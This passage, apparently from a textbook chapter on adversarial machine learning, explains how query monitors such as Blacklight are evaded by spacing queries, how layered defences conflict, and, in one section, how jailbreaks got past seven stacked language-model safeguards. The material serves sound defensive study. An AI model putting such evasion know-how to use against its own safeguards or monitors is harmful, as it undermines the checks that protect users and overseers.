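Blacklight makes extra accounts useless by comparing each query with those of every customer. This requires a fast comparison, which Blacklight achieves with fingerprints:

1. Round every colour value to coarse steps of 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which removes most very small changes.
2. Write the image out as one long row and take every run of 20 consecutive values. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
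3. Turn each run into a number with a hash function, whose output changes completely if any value in the run changes. A secret random value in the calculation keeps attackers from predicting the numbers.
4. Sort the numbers and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if more than 25 of the 50 numbers match those of any one earlier query.

A change to one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so three such changes replace about one number in the fingerprint on average. Searching 100,000 stored fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, and a million of them fit in about 2 gigabytes.

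Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four sets of images, including the GTSRB road signs, and allowed up to 100,000 queries per attack. Blacklight usually flagged an attack within seven queries, but took 19 to 48 for the Boundary Attack. When it rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded on any of the four sets. Some of these results are weak evidence for the defence, because fewer than half the runs of two of the attacks on the road signs finished within 100,000 queries even without it.

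The store needs resetting periodically, perhaps once a day, so an attacker could stop after each rejection and resume after the next reset. On CIFAR-10, the fastest attack, HopSkipJump, would have needed 1,092 resets, or about three years at one reset a day.

Li, Shan and colleagues also tried to evade Blacklight themselves by adding noise to the queries, shifting and rotating them, and lengthening the attacks' steps. Blacklight detected every attack that succeeded, but an attack counted as detected if Blacklight flagged it at any time before it succeeded. Flagging an attack once is much easier than rejecting enough queries to stop an attacker who keeps going.

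### How rejections helped the attackers

An attacker learns from each rejection that the query was too close to an earlier one. Chen, Carlini and Wagner considered this leak in their own design and estimated that an attacker could extract only about 5.6 bits of information per cancelled account. Because accounts can be cheap to replace, Blacklight rejects queries without cancelling accounts. This lets an attacker test whether two images are too similar as often as they like, using only a query each time.

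Feng and colleagues built an attack strategy called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS) that exploits the leak. It uses early queries to estimate how far apart later ones must be, spaces the attack's queries accordingly, and replaces any that the defence still rejects. The attacker does not need to know the model's internals or which stateful defence is in place.

They added this strategy to six existing attacks. NES and Square use the model's scores, while HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree and the Boundary Attack use only labels. They tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, CelebA-HQ (celebrity portraits) and malware for industrial devices. Each attack ran on 100 inputs, with at most 100,000 queries per input. The image attacks could change an image by at most 0.05 on a normalised scale, the same limit Li, Shan and colleagues had used.

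Without the new strategy, all six attacks had a success rate of 0% against Blacklight on all three image sets. The table gives their success rates with the strategy and the average number of queries per success.

| Attack | Answers used | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 100% (7,719) |
| Square | Scores | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 96% (211) |
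| HopSkipJump | Labels | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 77% (31,512) |
| QEBA | Labels | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 93% (8,931) |
| SurFree | Labels | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 98% (167) |
| Boundary | Labels | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 73% (1,974) |

The claim of near-100% success therefore holds for the best attack on each set of images, but not for every attack. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to make the model output a specific wrong label, while the other three attacks could make it output any wrong label.

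PIHA, a defence from 2023 that resembles Blacklight but uses a different fingerprint, did no better, with at least one attack reaching a 99% success rate on each set of images. SurFree evaded the malware defence, IIoT-SDA, 91% of the time even without the new strategy. With it, five of the six attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time and the Boundary Attack 30%. Those attacks changed a grid of numbers that represents each program, so the result doesn't show that working malware could evade the defence. The fourth defence, the 2019 detector, failed against ordinary attacks spread over several accounts.

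Part of the improvement came from continuing after a rejection. In the comparison runs without the strategy, each attack stopped at its first rejection. When SurFree replaced its rejected queries and continued, without first estimating the right spacing, its success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 79%. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA gained nothing from continuing alone and also needed to estimate the spacing.

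Feng and colleagues then tried to repair Blacklight by making its similarity test stricter, so that it also rejected less similar queries. The false alarm rate on about a million images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Running Blacklight and PIHA together left success rates between 63% and 95%. Two other image fingerprints, PHash and Facebook's PDQ, did not help against NES either.

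The leak also occurs with text. Blacklight cut the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, from 100% to 0% on film reviews. An early version of the new strategy for text raised the rate to 78%, although it had to change an average of 20% of the words.

### Was similarity a necessary step?

Li, Shan and colleagues called similarity between queries a "fundamental invariant" of query-based attacks. A successful result must lie within some small distance ε of the original image, and any two images that close to the original are within 2ε of each other. They concluded that an attacker would find it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to keep every query sufficiently different from all earlier ones.

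The argument is correct about distance, but Blacklight counts matching hash values instead, and two images can both lie within the budget and share almost none. A budget of 0.05 lets each colour value move by almost 13 of the 255 steps, and Blacklight's rounding bands are 50 steps wide. If colour values are spread evenly and each moves up or down by the full amount at random, about a quarter of them end up in another band. A run of 20 values keeps its hash only if all 20 stay in their bands, which has a probability of 0.745²⁰, or about 0.3%.

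An attacker has to send related queries near the target image, but those queries do not have to match under Blacklight's test. Existing attacks sent matching queries because their designers had no reason to avoid doing so. Avoiding matches takes more queries, because queries that are farther apart give a rougher estimate of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 900 queries against an undefended model and about 1,500 against Blacklight. Commercial services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the defence added less than a dollar to the attacker's bill. The largest increase, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, was about $18. In the notation used earlier, *c′* − *c* was close to zero for anyone who knew how to adapt.

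### Judging many queries together

A defence could instead look for the pattern that a whole attack makes across its queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence of the same name (QPA) that links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is negligible. In the resulting graphs, an attack produces a cluster of trial queries around one image, then a step to a new image with another cluster around it. Honest queries mostly stay isolated or form small, irregular groups.

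QPA gives each connected graph *G* an anomaly score, which is the sum of the similarities along its links:

score(*G*) = Σ similarity of each linked pair.

If an attacker keeps every query's similarity to its nearest neighbour at 0.3, below a rejection threshold of 0.5, no single query looks suspicious. But a graph of 600 such queries has a score of 599 × 0.3, or about 180. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose a sum because an average would stay at 0.3 however long the attack lasted. A statistical test picks out graphs with unusually high scores, and a small neural network then checks whether the shape of those with more than 15 queries resembles an attack.

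QPA held the average success rate of the six attacks using the OARS strategy to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% for Blacklight and 87.72% for PIHA. In one ImageNet run, NES evaded Blacklight after 3,075 queries and PIHA after 2,839. Against QPA, it ran out of usable directions after 614 queries, even though every pair's similarity had stayed below the threshold.

The highest success rates against QPA were 20% for Square and 18% for QEBA, both on CIFAR-10. These attacks sometimes succeed within ten queries, before the graph is large enough for the network to examine. Blacklight compares pairs of queries, so it can respond from the second query. On standard attacks, it raised its first alarm after about 5 queries on average, compared with about 20 for QPA.

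Tests of QPA included two adaptive attacks, OARS and query blinding. OARS adapted to QPA's rejections during the tests, which makes them more convincing than tests with fixed attacks. But both strategies are older than QPA and aim to make pairs of queries less similar. An attacker who knows about the graph might instead try to break it into pieces, for example by working on several images in short bursts or by adding uploads that change its shape. Low success rates for OARS do not show how well QPA would resist such an attack.

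### False alarms

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the road-sign service would wrongly reject 1,000 of every million honest queries, so if it receives a million a day, it makes 1,000 such errors daily. A customer whose upload fails can perhaps try another photograph, but the same rate is far more damaging if the company cancels accounts instead. If errors are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 honest queries has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of triggering at least one alarm.

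The share of attackers among customers matters too. In most of Li, Zhang and colleagues' detection tests, one query in 100 was part of an attack. QPA flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of honest ones on average, so about 96% of flagged queries would come from attackers. If only one query in 10,000 were part of an attack, about 19% of flagged queries would come from attackers, so most of the people QPA interrupted would be innocent.

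These rates also depend on honest queries being largely unrelated. Customers of a road-sign service might upload video, in which each frame is nearly the same as the last. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this with frames from 100 randomly chosen YouTube videos of faces, repeating the test ten times. Blacklight rejected 31.68% of the frames, PIHA 23.66% and QPA 0.23%. A minute of video at 25 frames per second has 1,500 frames, so Blacklight would reject about 475 of them and QPA three or four. The rates might be lower for video from a moving car, which changes faster than video of a face, although a car waiting at a junction records an almost still picture.

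The company could exempt video customers from the similarity check, but an attacker could then register as one. A separate video service that returns one answer per clip would be safer, because an attacker who tried out changes frame by frame would learn much less from each upload.

No choice of threshold removes this conflict, because a looser test misses attackers who space out their queries and a stricter one rejects more honest customers. In 2023, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of feature extractors and showed how the trade-off affects an attack's progress. A better feature extractor can ease the trade-off, but only to the extent that honest and hostile queries differ in the features it measures. When Feng and colleagues tried to repair Blacklight, for example, false alarms more than quadrupled and most attacks still succeeded.

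### Changing the answers instead of rejecting the query

The service could try to stop the leak by returning a random label for a suspicious query instead of announcing a rejection, so that the attacker does not know which answers to trust. Feng and colleagues doubt that this would work for long, because an attacker could recognise random answers from their distribution. It could also cause the service to misclassify unaltered images. For example, somebody might upload the same stop sign twice and get a random label the second time.

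Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggested cancelling accounts only at fixed query counts, each 10% higher than the last, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the alarm. The delay gives the attacker at most 10% more queries per account. It limits what the attacker learns from cancellations only where accounts are expensive.

Other defences change the scores for every customer and keep no record of queries. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), published in 2022, alters the scores so that small changes in them mislead the attacker. Suppose an attacker's change to the input lowers the true score for "stop" from 0.98 to 0.97. A service that reversed the order of scores between 0.90 and 1.00 would report a rise from 0.92 to 0.93, and the attacker would abandon a useful change. Dashed Line Defense, from February 2026, also alters the returned scores.

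In this simplified example, an attacker who took larger steps could still see the overall trend. If the true score fell to 0.88, and the service reversed the scores between 0.80 and 0.90 in the same way, it would report 0.82, well below the 0.92 it reported at the start. The attacker would need bigger changes and perhaps more queries, much as with Blacklight. Feng and colleagues did not test AAA, so their results neither support nor refute it.

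Altering scores doesn't stop attacks that use only labels. The company could return only labels to everyone, which would make some attacks need more queries. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, NES used scores and needed about 10,600 queries to produce a chosen wrong label, and it always succeeded. HopSkipJump and QEBA used only labels, needed about 28,000 and 38,000 queries, and succeeded half the time. But SurFree, which also uses only labels, needed about 1,000 queries to produce any wrong label. Customers who use the scores to decide when a person should check a sign would lose them for a modest gain in security.

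### Attackers who copy the model

Somebody who wants to copy the road-sign model, rather than alter a particular sign, needs the service's answers to a wide range of images to use as labels for training their own model. They would learn little about how the service classifies the other 42 kinds of sign from queries bunched around one stop sign.

PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, was an early detector of attempts to copy a model. Attackers at the time generated many of their queries by altering a small set of starting images. PRADA measures how far each new query lies from earlier ones and raises an alarm if the distances no longer follow the bell-shaped normal distribution seen in honest traffic. In the paper's tests, it detected all previously known copying attacks without a false alarm.

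Chen, Carlini and Wagner identified two weaknesses in PRADA. It compares raw pixels, so an attacker can disturb the distances between queries with small shifts or changes in brightness. It also checks only the overall distribution of those distances, so an attacker can add dummy queries until the distribution looks normal again. This takes more queries but no special skill.

Attackers can also avoid artificial images. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz copied models by sending them ordinary photographs from other collections and training on the answers. Such photographs need not be unusually similar to one another. Atli, Szyller and colleagues responded later that year with a detector that separated these photographs from a service's normal inputs. It would flag a customer who sent the road-sign service pictures of birds and kitchens. But photographs of real road signs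 are easy to collect, and the team also found that an attacker with more realistic inputs could still copy complex models and evade the known defences.

Similarity is therefore a weaker basis for detecting copying than for detecting evasion. What copying does require is a large number of answers, and the company can limit these with quotas and prices. An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, as before, and a quota low enough to prevent copying may be too low for an honest customer with a fleet of vehicles. Shorter answers help a little, since a bare label contains less information than a full set of scores. (Watermarking a model can help its owner recognise a copy, but only after the theft.)

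### Attackers who do most of the work offline

An attacker who has a copy of the model, or a substitute for it, can find a harmful pattern offline, as Microsoft's red team did. The service may then receive only one query, to check the pattern, or none if the attacker applies it directly to a road sign. A test that looks for similar queries cannot detect a single query that resembles no earlier one.

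A few test queries might be enough to reveal an attacker. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated attackers who could estimate the gradient perfectly from the model's answers and so needed very few queries. Blacklight detected 81% of attacks that averaged 3.1 queries and all attacks that averaged 6.3. However, these simulated attackers did not try to space out their queries.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner tried a mixed attack that sent 8,192 widely spaced queries about one image, trained a small substitute model on the answers, and used that model to develop the altered image. The attack succeeded only 14% of the time, but it raised 82 alarms, fewer than any other attack they tried. They suggested that better-chosen queries might improve it.

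To counter attacks prepared entirely offline, Blacklight's designers and Chen, Carlini and Wagner recommend adding ensemble adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model on altered images developed against several other models. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested it on CIFAR-10 with a substitute model trained on the same data as the target, which favours the attacker. A simple one-step attack that could cause any wrong answer succeeded 73.8% of the time against an ordinary model and 14.4% against the retrained one. The retrained model also misclassified 14.6% of unaltered images, so the attack caused practically no additional errors. The ordinary model misclassified only 7.8% of unaltered images, so retraining nearly doubled the number of wrong answers honest users got.

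When Li, Shan and colleagues combined this training with Blacklight, a standard substitute-model attack on CIFAR-10 failed every time. Both tests used small, faint changes and methods that were already public in 2020. They do not cover a printed patch developed on a substitute model.

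## Combining defences into layers

Each defence available to the road-sign company leaves gaps. Adversarial training resists faint noise but not a sticker, masking resists one small sticker but not false LiDAR points, and a query monitor does not help against an attacker who works offline. The company can layer several defences to cover these gaps, but the combination may protect less than expected because one defence may undo another or several may miss the same attacks.

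### What makes a layer modular

A layer is modular if the company can replace it without retraining the rest of the system, and if it keeps its benefit when other layers are added. Easy replacement matters because attackers often find ways round a defence. If the old layers keep their benefit, the company can add a new one without retesting them all.

The query monitor nearly meets both conditions. It compares uploads with earlier uploads and works separately from the model, so the company could replace Blacklight with QPA without changing anything else. Adversarial training meets neither condition, because its effect is spread over all the model's parameters. Changing the training attacks produces a new model, and any layer tuned to the old one must be checked again. Lin and colleagues, for example, trained their purifier to correct the mistakes of one classifier.

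PatchCleanser is somewhere between the two. Its software accepts any classifier, but on road signs its guarantee covered few images until the experimenters trained the networks on masked images. If the company installed a new model without that training, the masking would still run, but the guarantee would cover far fewer images.

The benefit of a layer can depend on the order in which the layers run. Suppose the company uses both purification and masking. If the purifier runs first, it redraws the whole picture, so a sticker can influence pixels well outside its own area. A mask of the planned size then no longer hides all of the sticker's influence, and PatchCleanser's proof fails. If the masks are applied first, the mask that covers the sticker removes its influence before the picture reaches the purifier. The purifier and classifier then count as a single model in the proof, which holds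 as long as the purifier always returns the same output for the same picture.

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) has a similar weakness, because its proof requires that one poisoned recording affect only one part of the training data. A filter such as spectral signatures scores each example against the average of its class, so one added recording can change which other recordings the filter removes across many parts. DPA's certificate then no longer limits the effect of that recording. The company can repair the proof by running the filter separately within each part, although each filter then has fewer examples. Holding back recordings in which the sensors disagree does not break the proof, because each decision depends only on the recording being checked.

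### Defences before, during and after training

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) sorts defences by the stage at which they act. A defence before training changes the data, one during training changes the training procedure, and one after training changes the finished model, its inputs or its outputs. The road-sign company has candidate defences for each stage.

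| Stage | Possible layer | What replacing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Limits on recordings from each vehicle | A new rule, which takes effect at the next monthly training |
| Before training | Filter for poisoned examples | A new filter, which also takes effect at the next training |
| During training | Adversarial training, or training on masked images | A new model, and fresh checks of every layer tuned to the old one |
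| During training | DPA | New training of all the voting models |
| After training | Pruning, which removes parameters that seem to serve a backdoor | A fresh copy of the unpruned model |
| After training | Masking or purification of inputs | A new module, and sometimes a retrained model |
| After training | Consistency checks over time and between sensors | New rules and thresholds |
| After training | Query monitor | New software and an empty record of queries |

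The layers before training are easy to replace only because the company retrains every month anyway. A company that trained its model once would have to retrain it to benefit from a better filter.

Combining defences can also multiply the computation required. Double masking classifies an image at least 36 times, and DPA with 50 models runs all 50 for each classification. Together they would need 1,800 model runs for one upload, before any second round of masking.

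### How one defence can undo another

*Amulet* (2025) presents a software library for studying two effects. Defences against different risks can conflict with each other, and a single defence can raise or lower a risk it was not meant to address. Adversarial training, for example, can make a model leak more about its training data and treat groups of people less equally.

*Amulet* cites earlier work by Duddu and others that attributes many of these side effects to overfitting and memorisation. A defence that changes how closely a model fits individual training examples also changes the model's exposure to every attack that exploits that fit. This can help the defender. Differentially private training, for instance, is mainly meant to protect privacy, but it also weakens poisoned examples because it limits how much any one example can change the model. There is still no comprehensive evaluation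 of these side effects.

Conflicts between defences have a more precise definition. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, compare each defence's score when it works alone with its score in the combination. Write φ₁ and φ₂ for the scores alone, φ₁′ and φ₂′ for the scores together, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ for the largest acceptable losses. The combination is effective if

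φ₁ − φ₁′ < *t*₁ and φ₂ − φ₂′ < *t*₂,

and if the model's ordinary accuracy also falls by less than a set amount. Otherwise the two defences conflict. In their experiments they tolerated a loss of 10 percentage points in ordinary accuracy and in accuracy under attack. The right thresholds depend on the application, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same measurements.

The main example is a watermark that lets an owner recognise a stolen model. The watermark is technically a backdoor, which the owner plants by adding perhaps 100 unusual images with chosen labels to the training data and keeping them secret. If a suspect model gives those images the same odd labels, it is probably a copy.

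A defence that weakens backdoors will therefore tend to weaken the watermark too. Differentially private training limits the influence of every training image, including the secret ones, and in the experiments it sharply reduced the model's accuracy on the secret images. Adversarial training also suppresses such watermarks, because it makes the model's behaviour smoother and leaves less room for isolated exceptions. Szyller and Asokan trained more than 1,000 models on small images and found no settings under which both methods in a conflicting pair worked well. Redesigning the ownership check removed the conflict with private training but not the one with adversarial training.

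A watermark does not defend against evasion or poisoning, but the road-sign company might want one in case a customer copies its model. It would then have to choose between the watermark and adversarial training, or look for another way to check ownership. Dataset inference, which looks for signs of copying in how a suspect model responds to the owner's private training data, remained effective alongside adversarial training.

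### The DEF\CON procedure

Testing every combination of defences is expensive, so Duddu and colleagues designed a procedure called DEF\CON that predicts conflicts without training any models. It rests on two causes of conflict: a later defence removes a risk that an earlier defence exploits, or a later defence overrides the earlier one's changes. For two defences, applied in a known order, the user answers up to three questions:

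1. Do both defences act at the same stage? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or the whole training set? If so, predict a conflict, because these changes may overwrite the earlier ones. If it changes only particular examples or answers, or changes nothing, predict that the defences are compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on something that is normally a risk, such as a backdoor, and does the later defence reduce that risk, even by accident? Predict a conflict only if both are true.

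A backdoor watermark followed by adversarial training fails question 3 because the watermark relies on a risk that adversarial training could remove. Adversarial training followed by a query monitor passes because adversarial training doesn't rely on any risk that the monitor could remove.

To combine three or more defences, the user applies the procedure to pairs of them. If several defences act at the same stage, the user tries different orders until one produces no conflict, then compares that group with the defences at the other stages. A single conflicting pair rules out the whole combination.

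Duddu and colleagues compared DEF\CON with a simpler rule, which treats two defences as compatible exactly when they act at different stages. They used balanced accuracy, the mean of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of compatible pairs recognised + share of conflicting pairs recognised).

On eight combinations that earlier researchers had tested, DEF\CON recognised four of the five compatible pairs and all three conflicts, which gives a score of ½ (0.8 + 1) = 90%. The simpler rule recognised the same number of compatible pairs but none of the conflicts, so it scored 40%, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin. The eight combinations are a weak test of DEF\CON, because its designers had used earlier work of this kind to refine it.

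Thirty new combinations give better evidence. DEF\CON recognised all 22 compatible pairs and five of the eight conflicts, for a score of 81%. Adjusting the settings then resolved one of the conflicts DEF\CON had missed, which raised the score to 86%. The simpler rule scored 36% and again recognised no conflicts, because every conflict was between defences at different stages, where that rule never predicts one.

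These scores somewhat overstate how well DEF\CON works. All five conflicts it recognised in the new set were versions of one problem, a watermark followed by a defence against backdoors. Its errors on the new set were also all of the more dangerous kind, in which it classed a conflicting pair as compatible.

One of the conflicts that DEF\CON missed affects the road-sign company. DEF\CON predicts that adversarial training can be safely followed by pruning, because the two act at different stages and adversarial training exploits no risk. On small pictures of clothing, pruning cut the model's accuracy under attack from 76.59% to 46.00%. On photographs of faces, accuracy under attack fell from 37.38% to zero, and adjusting the settings did not remove the conflict. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the parameters that store a backdoor overlap with those that resist altered inputs.

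This problem did not show up in ordinary accuracy. After pruning, accuracy on unaltered photographs of faces rose from 73.38% to 80.28%, the same as for a model with no defence, so a company that checked only those photographs would have recorded an improvement.

Duddu and colleagues left out ten pairs of defences that both act during training, so they did not test DEF\CON's prediction that the second defence in such a pair overrides the first. That prediction would matter to the road-sign company if it combined adversarial training with training on masked images. They also tried only a few combinations of three defences, and all the experiments used the same two sets of small images. DEF\CON cannot detect the damage that a filter does to DPA's certificate, because the filter does not exploit a risk. It is useful for ruling out bad combinations with little effort, but combinations it predicts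 to be compatible still need testing.

### How often two layers miss the same attack

Two compatible layers may still add little to each other if their failures are correlated, meaning that they tend to miss the same attacks.

Let *B*₁ equal 1 when the first layer misses an attack and 0 when it stops the attack, and define *B*₂ in the same way for the second layer. The layers miss attacks with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *B*₁*B*₂ equals 1 only when both miss, so its average, E[*B*₁*B*₂], is the joint failure rate. The covariance of the two variables is

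E[*B*₁*B*₂] − *p*₁*p*₂,

and the standard deviation of each is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. Rearranging gives

joint failure rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one layer misses 20% of attacks and another misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the correlation ρ is zero and both miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of attacks. If ρ is 0.5, the joint miss rate rises by 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points, to 8%. The better layer alone misses 10%, so adding the weaker layer catches only a fifth of the attacks the better one misses, compared with four fifths if their failures were independent.

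In this example, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.67, because the share of attacks that both layers miss cannot exceed the 10% that the better layer misses. At that limit, the weaker layer stops none of the attacks that the better one misses. The limit depends on the two failure rates, so a correlation of 0.5 can mean considerable overlap for one pair of layers and less for another.

When attacks are rare, adding a layer can reject too many honest uploads to be worthwhile, even if the layers fail independently. Suppose the company receives a million uploads a day, of which 100 are attacks, and the better layer lets ten of those attacks through. Adding the weaker layer stops eight more if the layers' failures are independent, or two more if their correlation is 0.5. If the weaker layer also rejects 0.1% of honest uploads, the company loses about 1,000 honest uploads a day to stop those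 two or eight attacks.

The formula describes a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker can change the set. If 2% of attacks get past both layers, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. An attacker who optimises against the whole system has a higher chance, because each attempt uses what earlier ones revealed about inputs that both layers miss.

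Sometimes the layers make the attacker's search harder than the formula predicts. An input that gets past masking may be the kind that a consistency check rejects, and there may be no input that gets past both. Rates from separate tests can therefore overstate or understate how hard the complete system is to attack.

### Ensembles of weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined whether several weak defences make a strong one. It tested three combined defences on small images against attackers who knew the model and every part of the defence.

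Feature squeezing combines two methods that look complementary. Reducing the number of colours removes small changes to many pixels, while a median filter removes large changes to a few. The system classifies the original picture and both simplified versions, then raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. Its designers reported that it detected attacks with 99.74% accuracy when the attackers didn't know about it.

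He et al. first attacked colour reduction and the median filter separately. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they fooled the model on every image they tried, whichever defence was in use. Colour reduction forced them to make larger changes, with an average ℓ₂ distance of 0.945 compared with 0.214 for the undefended model, but they judged these changes still too small to see. The median filter forced no increase, with an average of 0.205. The combined system was not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

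Another combination joined three detectors that researchers had designed independently. An attacker could get past all three with changes only slightly larger than those needed to get past the strongest one alone. Altered images that fooled one defence often fooled others, which may explain why the combination added so little protection. These experiments show that layers with different mechanisms can share a weakness, but they do not rule out a better combination, because they covered only a few defences and used at most 100 images from each dataset.

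*ATHENA* (2020) proposes using many weak defences together. Each one applies a different transformation to the input and has its own classifier, trained on pictures transformed in the same way. The system then combines the classifiers' answers, for example by majority vote. *ATHENA* argues that each transformation works well against some attacks and badly against others, so two or three cannot cope with every attacker, but a large and varied collection can include some that work where others fail.

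This design is modular in the first sense, since a developer can retrain one classifier without touching the others. It is harder to establish whether the benefit would survive an attack designed against the whole collection. Existing attacks may affect the classifiers differently only because nobody designed those attacks that way. An attacker who knows the transformations can search for one change that fools most of the classifiers, as He and colleagues did with smaller collections.

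### Seven safeguards around a language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured correlated failure directly, although for text rather than images. They studied seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model answer a harmful request. Their main experiments used Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 that is easy to jailbreak. They chose a weak model because nobody can measure how often two safeguards fail together if they hardly ever fail.

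The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that attackers got the model to answer, averaged over three runs, and the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

| Protection | How it works | Attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own training | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood filter | Rejects text that the model rates as improbable | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Anomaly statistic | Rejects unusual sequences of word fragments | 0.74 | 0.08 |
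| Early probe | Classifies the model's internal signals near the input | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Middle probe | Classifies internal signals halfway through the model | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Safety prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Perturbation vote | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Guard model | A separate model checks prompts and answers | 0.03 | 0.26 |
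| All except the guard model | Six layers | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| All seven | Seven layers | 0.02 | 0.83 |

The guard model provided almost all the protection. Adding the other six layers lowered attack success from 0.03 to 0.02, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and more than tripled false refusals.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measures of joint failure, which people often confuse:

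- Vulnerability to the same requests: attackers prepare separate prompts for each safeguard, and the researchers check whether the same harmful requests succeed against both.
- Failure on the same prompt: both safeguards receive identical prompts. The formula for joint failure applies to this measure.
- Failure of the assembled system: attackers work against all the layers running together, as they would in practice.

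For the first measure, they needed a baseline, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and that alone makes two safeguards appear to fail together. They ran the same attack repeatedly on the undefended model and found an average correlation of 0.620 between two runs. The 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646, and none was distinguishably above the baseline.

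This does not mean that the safeguards failed independently, which would give a correlation near zero. Most of the association came from the requests. After the researchers allowed for how easily each request succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.110 or less, but only because the guard model blocked nearly everything, which left few failures to compare.

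The second measure, correlation, could easily have misled the researchers. On 800 shared prompts, the likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the model's own answers. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. The high correlations reflected the fact that these safeguards blocked few or no prompts, which the researchers could tell only because they had also run the undefended model on the same prompts.

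The third measure is the one that matters to a company, and separate tests predicted it badly. The six weaker safeguards together should have let through 0.473, based on the requests that got past all six in separate attacks, but they let through 0.573. Four pairs of safeguards also did worse than predicted, and none of them did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses more readily, the six layers let through 0.063, against a predicted 0.013.

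False refusals were also more common than predicted. A harmless request gets an answer only if every layer allows it. In separate tests, at least one safeguard refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. If the safeguards had refused requests independently of one another, the total would have been 81. In the separate tests they tended to refuse the same requests, which should have kept the total lower, but interactions between them more than cancelled this advantage. The safety prompt and the perturbation vote change what the model generates, so the other layers were no longer working under the conditions of the separate tests.

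The results also depended heavily on the attacker. A second kind of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first, using about a thirtieth of the search effort. A company that had kept only the guard model because of the first test would have overestimated its protection. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, and it was sometimes inconsistent. Using a person's decisions instead, for the responses that person had checked, did not change the finding about pairs.

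### What is known about layers for sensor data

This study's numbers may not carry over to cameras, LiDAR or radar, because all seven safeguards surround one language model and work on the same conversation. The road-sign company can choose layers with less in common, such as a limit on recordings from each vehicle, a query monitor and a check for LiDAR shadows. An attacker would have to get past them at different times and by different means. But masking, purification and adversarial training all act on the same pixels and affect the same classifier, so their failures could be as closely related as those of the text safeguards.

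The attackers in the language-model study could try hundreds of prompts against a complete system, but someone with a printed patch gets fewer attempts on a real road unless they have a copy of the system to practise on. A physical object can also defeat several sensor layers at once. For example, a specially shaped traffic cone deceived both camera and LiDAR.

Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend layered checks for surveillance systems that use both ordinary and thermal cameras. They suggest making the detector more robust on single frames, watching for sudden changes in a tracked person's identity, and treating disagreement between the two kinds of camera as a warning. They see the interaction of these partial defences within the full system as the central issue, but their review includes no measurements of it. No public test appears to have combined defences against evasion, poisoning and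 probing on one sensor system.

In tests on digital images, attackers who spaced out their queries usually got past the query monitors Blacklight and PIHA even when the two were used together. Both monitors guard the same step. Blacklight combined with ensemble adversarial training, which guards a different route, stopped a standard attack prepared offline. These results give some reason to choose layers that cover different routes, but the evidence is limited because only the attackers who faced Blacklight and PIHA adapted to their target.

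## Testing a layered defence

When an attack on a layered defence fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may have been badly chosen. Researchers have often taken the failure of a badly chosen attack as evidence of a strong defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade in which adaptive attacks kept breaking newly published defences. The road-sign company can learn from the mistakes made in testing those defences before it tests its own system.

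### Defences that hid the gradient

Some defences make the gradient useless to attacks such as PGD, so these attacks fail to find images that still fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand attackers who knew the whole model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Three causes of masking each had a remedy:

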